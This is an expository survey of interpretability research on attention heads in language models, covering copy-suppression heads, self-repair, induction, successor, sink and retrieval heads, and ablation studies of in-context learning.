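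This is how the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed after the removal, then divided that change by the sum of the changes over all later components. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found contribute by copying instead. The name movers' output normally keeps them from attending to "Mary". Without it, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it, which raises its logit. They also respond to a different signal from the negative heads, since deleting the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding vector of "Mary" hardly affected most of them.

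A later negative head can also compensate for the removal of an earlier one. When L10H7 weakens the prediction of a token, L11H10, one layer later, has less to suppress. If L10H7 is removed, L11H10 suppresses more, so the effect of removing L10H7 alone understates its contribution.

Some repair involves no response from any component. Rushing and Nanda found it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, whose design leaves no attention head or MLP block after them. The rescaling before the logits is responsible. If the model divides the residual stream by S before a head's removal and by S′ afterwards, then

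change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a correct token's logit of 15. If removing the head shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit.

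The result depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda took one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens it helped most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of them when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. They also traced part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, and erase less when those components write less. These neurons follow the same logic as copy suppression, although the neurons involved change from prompt to prompt.

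Negative heads complicate the search for circuits in another way besides self-repair. A method that keeps only the components that make the right answer more likely will discard these heads, so the resulting circuit will assign copied tokens a higher probability than the full model does.

### Why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why training would produce a head like L10H7. It might reduce overconfidence, since training penalizes a confident wrong prediction heavily but rewards extra confidence in a right one only slightly. Consistent with this, L10H7 spreads the model's predictions more widely, while most heads narrow them. It might correct crude copying by earlier heads, which raise the probability of words because they have already appeared. Or it might cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for input and output, which tends to make a model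 repeat the current token. The last explanation can't fully account for copy suppression, because a weaker form also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

If suppression exists to correct copying, copying should come first in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found this order in the IOI task. They used Pythia models because Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint they measured forced-choice accuracy, the share of sentences in which "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John", where 0.5 is chance.

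Accuracy first fell well below chance. In the 160-million-parameter model it dropped to 0.317 at step 2,000 of 143,000, then rose close to perfect by the end of training. At the low point, the model gave the repeated name, "John", an average probability of 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for "Mary", and its top prediction was some other token in 98.7% of sentences. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout, so the model was not getting worse in general. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the same size.

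Copying heads cause part of it. At the low point, Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads whose removal helped the right answer (21 of 144 in the 160M model). On new sentences, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. None of 200 sets of similar heads in the 160M model had a comparable effect.

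A test of whether these heads copy was to replace only the information they read at the first "John" with information from a prompt that had another name there. The logit of "John" fell and the logit of the other name rose by about as much. In the two larger models, replacing the copying heads made up only part of the original deficit (0.70 and 0.54 on the main test sentences), so something else probably contributes there.

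The suppressing head develops later. For each model, Dahiya and Blondin took the head whose removal did the most damage at the end of training and traced it back through training. In the 160M model, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end. Its output along the direction that lowers "John" grew from almost nothing to a large value over the same period.

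They then copied the finished head's weights into the model at its low point and changed nothing else. As a control they copied in the finished weights of eight randomly chosen heads. The last two columns give the share of the total improvement in logit difference, from the low point to the end of training, that each transplant recovered:

| Model | Accuracy at low point | Accuracy with suppressing head | Recovered by suppressing head | Recovered by eight random heads |
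|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.317 | 0.687 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.293 | 0.893 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.363 | 0.810 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

Transplanting one head's weights was enough to reverse the model's preference at all three sizes. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160M model at only 0.363, so the early version was not just a weaker form of the finished one. Suppression accounts for only part of the recovery. In the 410M model, also transplanting the eight heads that most strongly raise the right name brought the share recovered to 88.1%.

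It is less clear that this head performs copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it. It attends to an earlier occurrence of "John" and lowers its logit, which fits the second and third steps of the definition. But the definition also requires a prediction of "John" from earlier layers to trigger the attention, and Dahiya and Blondin did not test that. The head could instead be responding to a repeated name.

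In one experiment on the finished 160M model, they replaced the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. The suppressing head's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. None of this effect was direct, so components between the block and the head must pass it on. These could be copying heads that predict "John" or heads that detect repetition. Removing the copying heads and measuring the suppressing head's attention, much as McDougall and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small, would help to distinguish the two. For now, the result supports the idea that suppression develops after copying, but it doesn't show how L10H7 itself formed.

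Copying also developed before suppression in other tests. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, the head that later suppressed the repeated name, a different one in each model, had almost no effect early in training, when information about that name was already hurting performance. Dahiya and Blondin also tested prompts that state the capital of one country, then of another, and then ask for the first. Accuracy fell to 0.083 before recovering to 0.917, and the head that makes the competing answer less likely was almost inactive during the dip. Why copying develops first is unknown, but suppression may be useless until there is a copied name to suppress.

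### False statements or any copied statement

A head that suppresses whatever the model is about to copy could make the model more truthful when the context contains a falsehood. Given the prompt "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 usually repeats "Indonesian". In a 2024 study of such prompts, Ortu and colleagues found that the model gave the true answer far more often when they strengthened heads L10H7 and L11H10. In their view, these heads favour facts by suppressing false statements. McDougall and colleagues' account implies that the heads would also suppress true statements.

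Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the two accounts against each other. They first repeated the original experiment, multiplying the attention that the heads give to the false word. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts with normal attention, 5,032 with attention multiplied by five and 5,274 with attention multiplied by ten. Strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to ten times had no such effect.

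Then they replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that the model only had to repeat it. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% with five times the attention and below 70% with ten times. In Pythia-6.9B, where they strengthened different heads, the share also fell below 70% with ten times the attention, and the model mostly answered "the" or "also" instead.

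This favours general copy suppression. Multiplying attention by ten is far outside a head's normal range, so the experiment is a poor measure of how strongly these heads suppress true statements in ordinary use. But the heads must normally give the true word some attention, because ten times zero is still zero.

Many of the extra true answers came from prompts in which the subject's name contained the answer, which made up 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts. It did so for only 23% of the others, and for 45% of them it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing one copied word therefore helps mainly when the prompt contains a better word to copy. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40% even when the subject's name didn't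 contain the answer, presumably because the larger model remembers more facts.

Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' influence depends on the subject matter. In GPT-2, the type of answer (a place or a language, for example) changed how strongly each head acted, but not whether it favoured the true or the false answer. The variation was larger in Pythia-6.9B, where two heads favoured the true answer for some types of question and the false one for others, so both appeared to have almost no effect when averaged over all questions. A head can therefore suppress copying in general, rather than falsehoods specifically, and still act more strongly on some topics than on others.

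### Negative heads in other models

In GPT-2 Medium, the weight test for attention identified two of the three heads that most strongly lower the prediction of the correct name in the IOI task. The evidence for larger models is thin. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post on the copy-suppression research, reports many heads in Llama models whose OV circuits tend to lower predictions of the tokens they attend to, but none as clean as L10H7. Suppression in larger models may not work mainly through the unembedding directions that made L10H7 interpretable.

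Two more recent studies found suppression in larger models but did not test the three steps. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct as they listed several answers to one question, such as cities in a country. The task requires a model to recall the possible answers and suppress those it has already given. Most heads contributed moderately to both recall and suppression. If that is typical of large models, a search for dedicated negative heads will miss much of the suppression.

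*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined how adding a negation to a prompt changes the answer in Google's Gemma 3 models. While the 12-billion-parameter model processed the negated prompt, the experimenters restored the outputs of five selected heads to their values without the negation. This moved the balance between the original answer and the alternative 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. The contrast was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 29.5% against 12.0%.

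One of the five heads resembles L10H7. Restoring only what the head read from the answer words in the prompt made the original answer about 14% more probable, so under negation the head reads a word from the context and lowers its probability. However, negation changes this head's behaviour, and it isn't known whether the model must already be predicting the answer for the head to suppress it.

Copy suppression also refers to a simpler mechanism in a toy model. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer, two-head transformer to sort lists of ten numbers. With ordinary lists, each head learned to copy a different range of numbers. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together and more evenly spaced, one head learned to copy every number, and the other learned to lower the model's score for every number it attended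 to.

The two heads attend to similar tokens, and their output tables have diagonals of opposite sign, as in GPT-2. But they work in parallel in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head has predicted. Its effect on confidence is also the reverse of L10H7's. Removing it left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly and made the model's predictions less certain. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppressing heads fine-tune copying heads, lowering confidence when the copying is often wrong and raising it when the copying is nearly always right. Only the third step occurs in this model, so a negative diagonal in the output table is not enough to identify the mechanism found in GPT-2 Small.

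## Surveys of heads within and across models

L10H7 is one head in one small model. To find out how common a kind of head is, researchers apply a behavioural test, such as the prefix-matching score, to every head in a model. Such a survey misses heads that do the same job in a way the test doesn't measure, and it can include heads that pass for an unrelated reason.

### Wider forms of induction

Models often have many induction heads that look redundant. One explanation is that the heads need different amounts of matching text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared two induction heads in GPT-2 Small, L5H1 and L5H5, on repeated random tokens. When only the current token matched an earlier one, L5H5 gave about 70% of its attention to the token after the match, while L5H1 gave it less than 30%. When two or more consecutive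 tokens matched, L5H1 also gave it more than 70%.

The same difference appeared in real text. Kissane and colleagues took passages in which a pair of tokens repeated ("A B C … A B") and replaced one "A" with a random token, so that only "B" still matched. L5H1's average attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5's was still 0.43. L5H1 is therefore a long-prefix induction head, which fits Scherlis's finding that two-token matches account for some of what induction heads contribute.

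Induction heads can also divide the work by type of text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer model without MLP blocks by estimating how much small random changes to a head's weights raise the loss. On the full mix of training text, the estimates for the model's two induction heads ended up nearly equal. On computer code, one head's estimate was clearly higher, and removing that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

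Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of a related word. In a text about writing with pens, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing". They tested the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on paragraphs with labelled relations. Whenever a head attended to the first item of a relation at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other token, they measured what share of its boost to the logits of earlier tokens went to the related item. For each of seven relations, such as "used for" and "part of", between 5 and 15 heads had high scores.

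The name "semantic induction head" is loose, because the test doesn't require the current token to match an earlier one. Ren and colleagues connect these heads to in-context learning because both appear after roughly 4 billion tokens of training. That is weak evidence, since many abilities develop early in training.

### Heads that copy whole words

Ordinary induction heads copy one token at a time. This can't explain how a model translates a list of words, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found what they call concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

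Their test can be illustrated with "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". At the last random token, an ordinary induction head raises the logit of "w". A head that carries the whole word should also help the model to predict "ax" one position later. Feucht and colleagues saved each head's output at the last random token and inserted it into a prompt that had different tokens in its first half:

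concept-copying score = average over words of [P(second token) with the head's output inserted − P(second token) without it]

To find ordinary induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. They ran both tests on four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two lists of top-scoring heads hardly overlapped. Heads with high concept-copying scores tended to attend to the last token of a word, where earlier research suggests that models store its meaning. Ordinary induction heads attended to the next token to be copied.

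The main causal test used prompts with ten words followed by a parallel list, such as their English translations. In Llama-2-7B, mean-ablating the concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying random tokens. When the token-level heads were ablated instead, the model could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate. It could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can do it. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token-level heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

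With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, dropping one phrase and changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B replaced a loop in Python code with a shorter, equivalent expression.

Feucht and colleagues also tested what information the concept heads carry. They saved the heads' output while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model gave the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of function vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Concept heads therefore carry a word's meaning in a form that the model can express in several languages.

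Individual heads divide less sharply between token induction and concept induction. One of the strongest token-level heads in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words, and the translation experiment worked best with about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's total. Concept induction may be something that many heads do to some extent.

### Successor heads

A successor head turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified these heads from their weights. They took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numerals, days, months and letters, and passed each token through the model's first MLP block and then a head's OV matrix. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the next item's logit more than that of any other item in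 the same sequence.

Researchers have found successor heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. Few heads come close to passing the test for successor heads. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a score of 87% on numerals for GPT-2 Small's best successor head, L9H1, compared with an average of about 3% for all heads.

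One head can handle several kinds of sequence because the model represents their items similarly. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found ten directions in the output of the first MLP block, one for each final digit. The vectors for "2", "32", "second" and "February" all contain the direction for 2. When they subtracted the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the direction for 7, the head predicted "eighth".

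Edits that raised the final digit worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits that lowered it usually failed, because the head has a general bias towards larger numbers. Edits along the same directions had no useful effect on days or letters, so the directions explain only part of what the head does.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. In most transformers it then attends to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

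The sink works as an off switch if the head writes almost nothing when it attends there. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes earlier evidence for this role and notes that sinks form even on random text. But recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, suggests that the sink holds information about the whole input.

The first position suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore never brings it information from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Many models also put a special token there to mark the start of the text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the effect of the position from that of the special token by swapping the special token with the one at position 16. The special token remained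 a sink after the move, and the token now in first position became one too, though the strength of the effect varied between models.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, counted the heads that attend mainly to the first token, defined as giving it at least 30 times the attention it would receive if attention were spread evenly. They made up 43% of heads in Pythia 160M, 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. These heads may still be useful. As with induction heads that find no match, the label may describe what a head does when it is inactive rather than its main function.

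### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that find a fact in a long document. They placed a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head scored a hit when the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token that the model was generating:

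retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copied / number of tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of a needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

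Disabling the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads brought every model below 50% on a new set of needle tests, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. Because the new tests resemble the ones used to pick the heads, results on other tasks are more informative. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered the score by up to 23%. It also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question, but hardly affected answers the model gave directly from memory. When a model made up an answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as one would expect if they were inactive.

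The retrieval score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find relevant text for the model to paraphrase or reason about, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Averaging the score also hides variation. In one version of Llama-2-7B, only 12 heads were active in every context that Wu and colleagues tried. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the active heads change from one generated token to the next, and that the heads with the best average scores are a poor substitute for the ones active at a given step.

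Fine-tuning largely preserves retrieval heads. Retrieval scores in a base model and its fine-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 for models from different families. Different families may still retrieve information in the same way, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and two separately trained models could have identical types of head in different places.

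### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two unrelated jobs, so a name such as "successor head" may describe only part of what a head does. They examined every head using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features, each ideally representing one concept. For each head, they inspected the ten features that it seemed to contribute to most. They based their estimate on finding only 14 heads for which all ten features were closely related.

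Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoders. The features of L10H2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses that begin with "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote test prompts for each behavior and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 raised the loss most on both sets of prompts.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on people's judgement of whether features are related, which depends on how broadly they define a head's job. L10H7 lowers the prediction of "Adobe" in one text and "love" in another, which looks like two jobs unless both are recognised as copy suppression. On the other hand, ten features are a small sample, and a head that looks consistent may also do something that they don't show.

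Gould and colleagues had already found a head with several functions by studying ordinary text. The best successor head in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0, also helps to complete acronyms, copies earlier tokens and favours numbers larger than one already mentioned. The weight test had correctly identified that the head predicts the next item in a sequence, but this accounted for only 38% of the head's reduction in loss. Another 29% fitted none of these four functions.

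Later surveys also found heads with more than one job. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that head L12H8 belongs to the induction circuit and is also among the five heads that best fit the attention pattern expected for each of two other jobs, moving names and comparing years. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that heads can change jobs during training. Some heads that became previous-token or induction heads had earlier helped to predict common short phrases.

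In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used weights to estimate how easily later heads can read what an earlier head writes. In GPT-2 Small, the output of L4H7 overlaps strongly with the inputs of many later heads, so it may support many tasks without a specialised role in any of them. They also found more previous-token and induction heads than the IOI study had labelled, so a list of heads from one task is likely to leave out others of the same type.

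A head can write unexpected information even when its matching rule is well understood. The original IOI study did not establish how induction heads mark the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found that their output records whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and" in a phrase such as "Mary and John". They replaced the output of the two layers that contain these heads with output from prompts that had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, compared with 43% when the replacement prompts changed only "and" to "alongside".

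### One task in three models

A type of head that recurs across models may not matter for the same tasks in each. Xu tested this with IOI in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total but uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in more than 99% of sentences.

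Xu selected heads by four attention patterns from the GPT-2 Small circuit. Besides previous-token and induction heads, these were name movers, which attend to the right name at the end of the sentence, and subject-inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it. Xu then mean-ablated each group. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, where a correct answer means that the right name beats every other token:

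| Group removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Subject-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, subject-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, this lowered performance by 0.5 points on average, far less than the 18-point drop from removing name movers. In OLMo, the random removals lowered it by 9.6 points on average, and the drops varied widely, so the 17-point drop from removing its name movers is less convincing.

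The models may be more alike than the table suggests. Removing subject-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads affect the choice of name in all three models. Backup heads may also hide some effects. Removing Pythia's name movers alone improved its accuracy, but removing them together with the subject-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points, much more than removing the subject-inhibition heads alone did. Xu tested one trained copy of each model, so the differences between models might come from chance in training as well as from architecture or data.

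Still, the results show why a matching attention pattern is weak evidence of a matching role. Xu's test for name movers measures only attention, so it could not distinguish them from negative heads such as L10H7, which attend to the same name but lower its logit. Pythia's group might therefore include negative heads, which would be one reason removing the group helped. Xu's own explanation is that earlier layers have already computed the answer by the time these heads read it.

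A head can also attend to the right token without helping the model answer. Xu gave the models prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and chose the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city. Removing them from Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention-sink heads, which attend mostly to the first token. When Xu excluded sink heads and chose again, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if those heads help. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where the sink heads were the ones that helped. Removing heads one at a time more reliably distinguished those that help from those that interfere.

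Simple induction recurs more consistently. In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found a small group of induction heads in every model tested. Removing them made the model worse at completing repeated pairs of random tokens. The evidence is weak for the three larger models, which completed only 1% to 5% of these sequences correctly even with all their heads intact. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, on text that included a code word to be recalled later. All six models learned to recall it, but they used different heads. Researchers can therefore expect to find a familiar type of head in a new model, but they have to locate it again and test what it does there.

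### Proteins, genomes and other architectures

Induction heads also form in models trained on proteins instead of human language. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, transformers that fill in missing amino acids in proteins. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations. Both models recovered a hidden amino acid about 99% of the time or more when the copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when the copies differed.

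In ESM-3, 149 heads consistently mattered for imperfect repeats, and Pomerants and colleagues sorted them by behaviour. Of these, 99 attended to positions at a fixed distance, as a previous-token head does, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and 7 were induction heads. Because ESM-3 uses the sequence on both sides of the position it is predicting, the induction heads attend to the corresponding position in the other copy instead of the token after a match.

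The circuit for imperfect repeats also handled exact ones, but the circuit for exact repeats could not fully handle imperfect ones. Handling natural proteins therefore seems to require the general copying mechanism plus parts specific to biology, including neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids.

Attention sinks have a counterpart in at least one model that isn't a transformer, Falcon-Mamba-7B. It is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens. Its computation can still be written as a table of how much each token draws on earlier ones. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found that the first token receives the largest share in this table, and that the effect strengthens in later layers.

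Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave the DNA model Evo 2 and ordinary language models equivalent pattern-completion tasks. Both kinds of model improved steadily each time the number of examples in the prompt grew by a fixed factor. In-context learning can therefore arise from training on DNA, but this evidence is only behavioural and doesn't establish that induction heads or any other shared mechanism produces the improvement.

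## Switching heads off to see what in-context learning needs

A model can contain a familiar type of head but barely depend on it, so researchers remove heads and measure what gets worse. They have done this most often to test whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. The first experiments suggested that they are, but later ones that separated induction heads from function vector (FV) heads reached a different conclusion about few-shot accuracy.

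### The first ablations

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing single heads from small models at many points in training and measuring how each removal changed the token-loss difference. In models without MLP blocks, almost all of this difference came from induction heads. They considered the results for small models with MLP blocks only suggestive, because attention heads and MLP blocks could also produce in-context learning together. They did not ablate their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

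The evidence for large models came from examples. In one prompt, each line named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number that stood for that combination of categories, as in "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". One induction head in the largest model directed about 65% of its attention from the colons to the correct positions in earlier lines. This looks like few-shot learning, but it is unclear whether the model's answers depended on the head, because the head was not ablated.

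In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model, on 14 tasks such as question answering and commonsense reasoning. They estimated the importance of each of its 4,608 heads from the head's output and how sensitive the loss was to that output. Then they removed the heads 10% at a time, least important first. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

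The important heads were partly the same across tasks. For one pair of tasks, the full rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.13, but 71% of the heads in the top 30% for one task were also in the top 30% for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Important heads also tended to have high prefix-matching scores. But Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads as a group, so they did not measure how much the tasks depend on them. Another type of head that scores well on prefix matching could produce the same overlap.

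In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed induction heads as a group. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages over ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

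Their main tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In the repetition task, the label for "X H X H" is "Foo" and the label for a random sequence such as "Z E W F" is "Bar". The recursion task uses sequences such as "V D D D", and centre-embedding uses sequences such as "X B V B X". In a word-pair task, a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") get one label, and a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier") get the other. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%:

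| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Removing 1% of the heads, or about ten, lowered performance by up to 31.6 percentage points. The effect depended on the task, and removing the same ten heads lowered performance on word pairs by only 3.2 points. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern with smaller drops, such as 14.7 points on repetition with 1% of heads removed.

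Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt, compared with none, improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On sentiment classification, removing the induction heads lowered ten-example accuracy by more than the examples had raised it, so the examples no longer helped at all. On hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

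Another experiment left the heads in place and blocked only part of their attention. On the letter tasks, a token could no longer attend to the labels, line breaks and colons that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in 1% of the heads did about as much harm as removing those heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more harm than removal. The result ties the effect to where these heads attend, but it doesn't establish that they copy what they find there, because a head that uses the labels to identify the task would lose the same information.

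The effect also depends on how many heads are removed, so a result for one group size may not hold for another. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding tasks. On tasks that depend on meaning, the model could make up for the loss of some induction heads.

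### How researchers identify FV heads

An FV head's output encodes the task, so the head can help even when the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, an antonym prompt might list "hot: cold", "big: small" and "up: down", then end with "fast:", so that the answer, "slow", doesn't appear in it.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt used a method from Todd and colleagues. They first averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot: small", "big: down", "up: cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted one head's average output while the model processed it:

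FV score = average of [P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by its task average) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)]

If the insertion raises the probability of "slow" from 4% to 10%, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts per task, with ten examples in each prompt, and averaged the scores over tasks.

A single head usually restores only part of the task information, so they also summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the result to the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most of their 12 models, though not in Pythia-2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

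FV heads tend to be in slightly later layers than induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each score, seven of the 12 models had no head on both lists, and in the other five the lists overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores are still related, because in most models the typical FV head was around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the typical induction head was equally high for FV score. Removing many heads by induction score will therefore remove some FV heads too.

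### Removing induction heads while sparing FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They switched off 1% to 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. To avoid testing heads on the tasks used to select them, they computed function vector (FV) scores on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others.

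At first they removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. The damage from removing FV heads and induction heads also became more similar as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two groups increasingly overlapped.

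The researchers then repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector (FV) score, and when they removed FV heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, removing the top 10% by induction score would mean switching off about 102 heads while leaving on the 20 with the highest FV scores.

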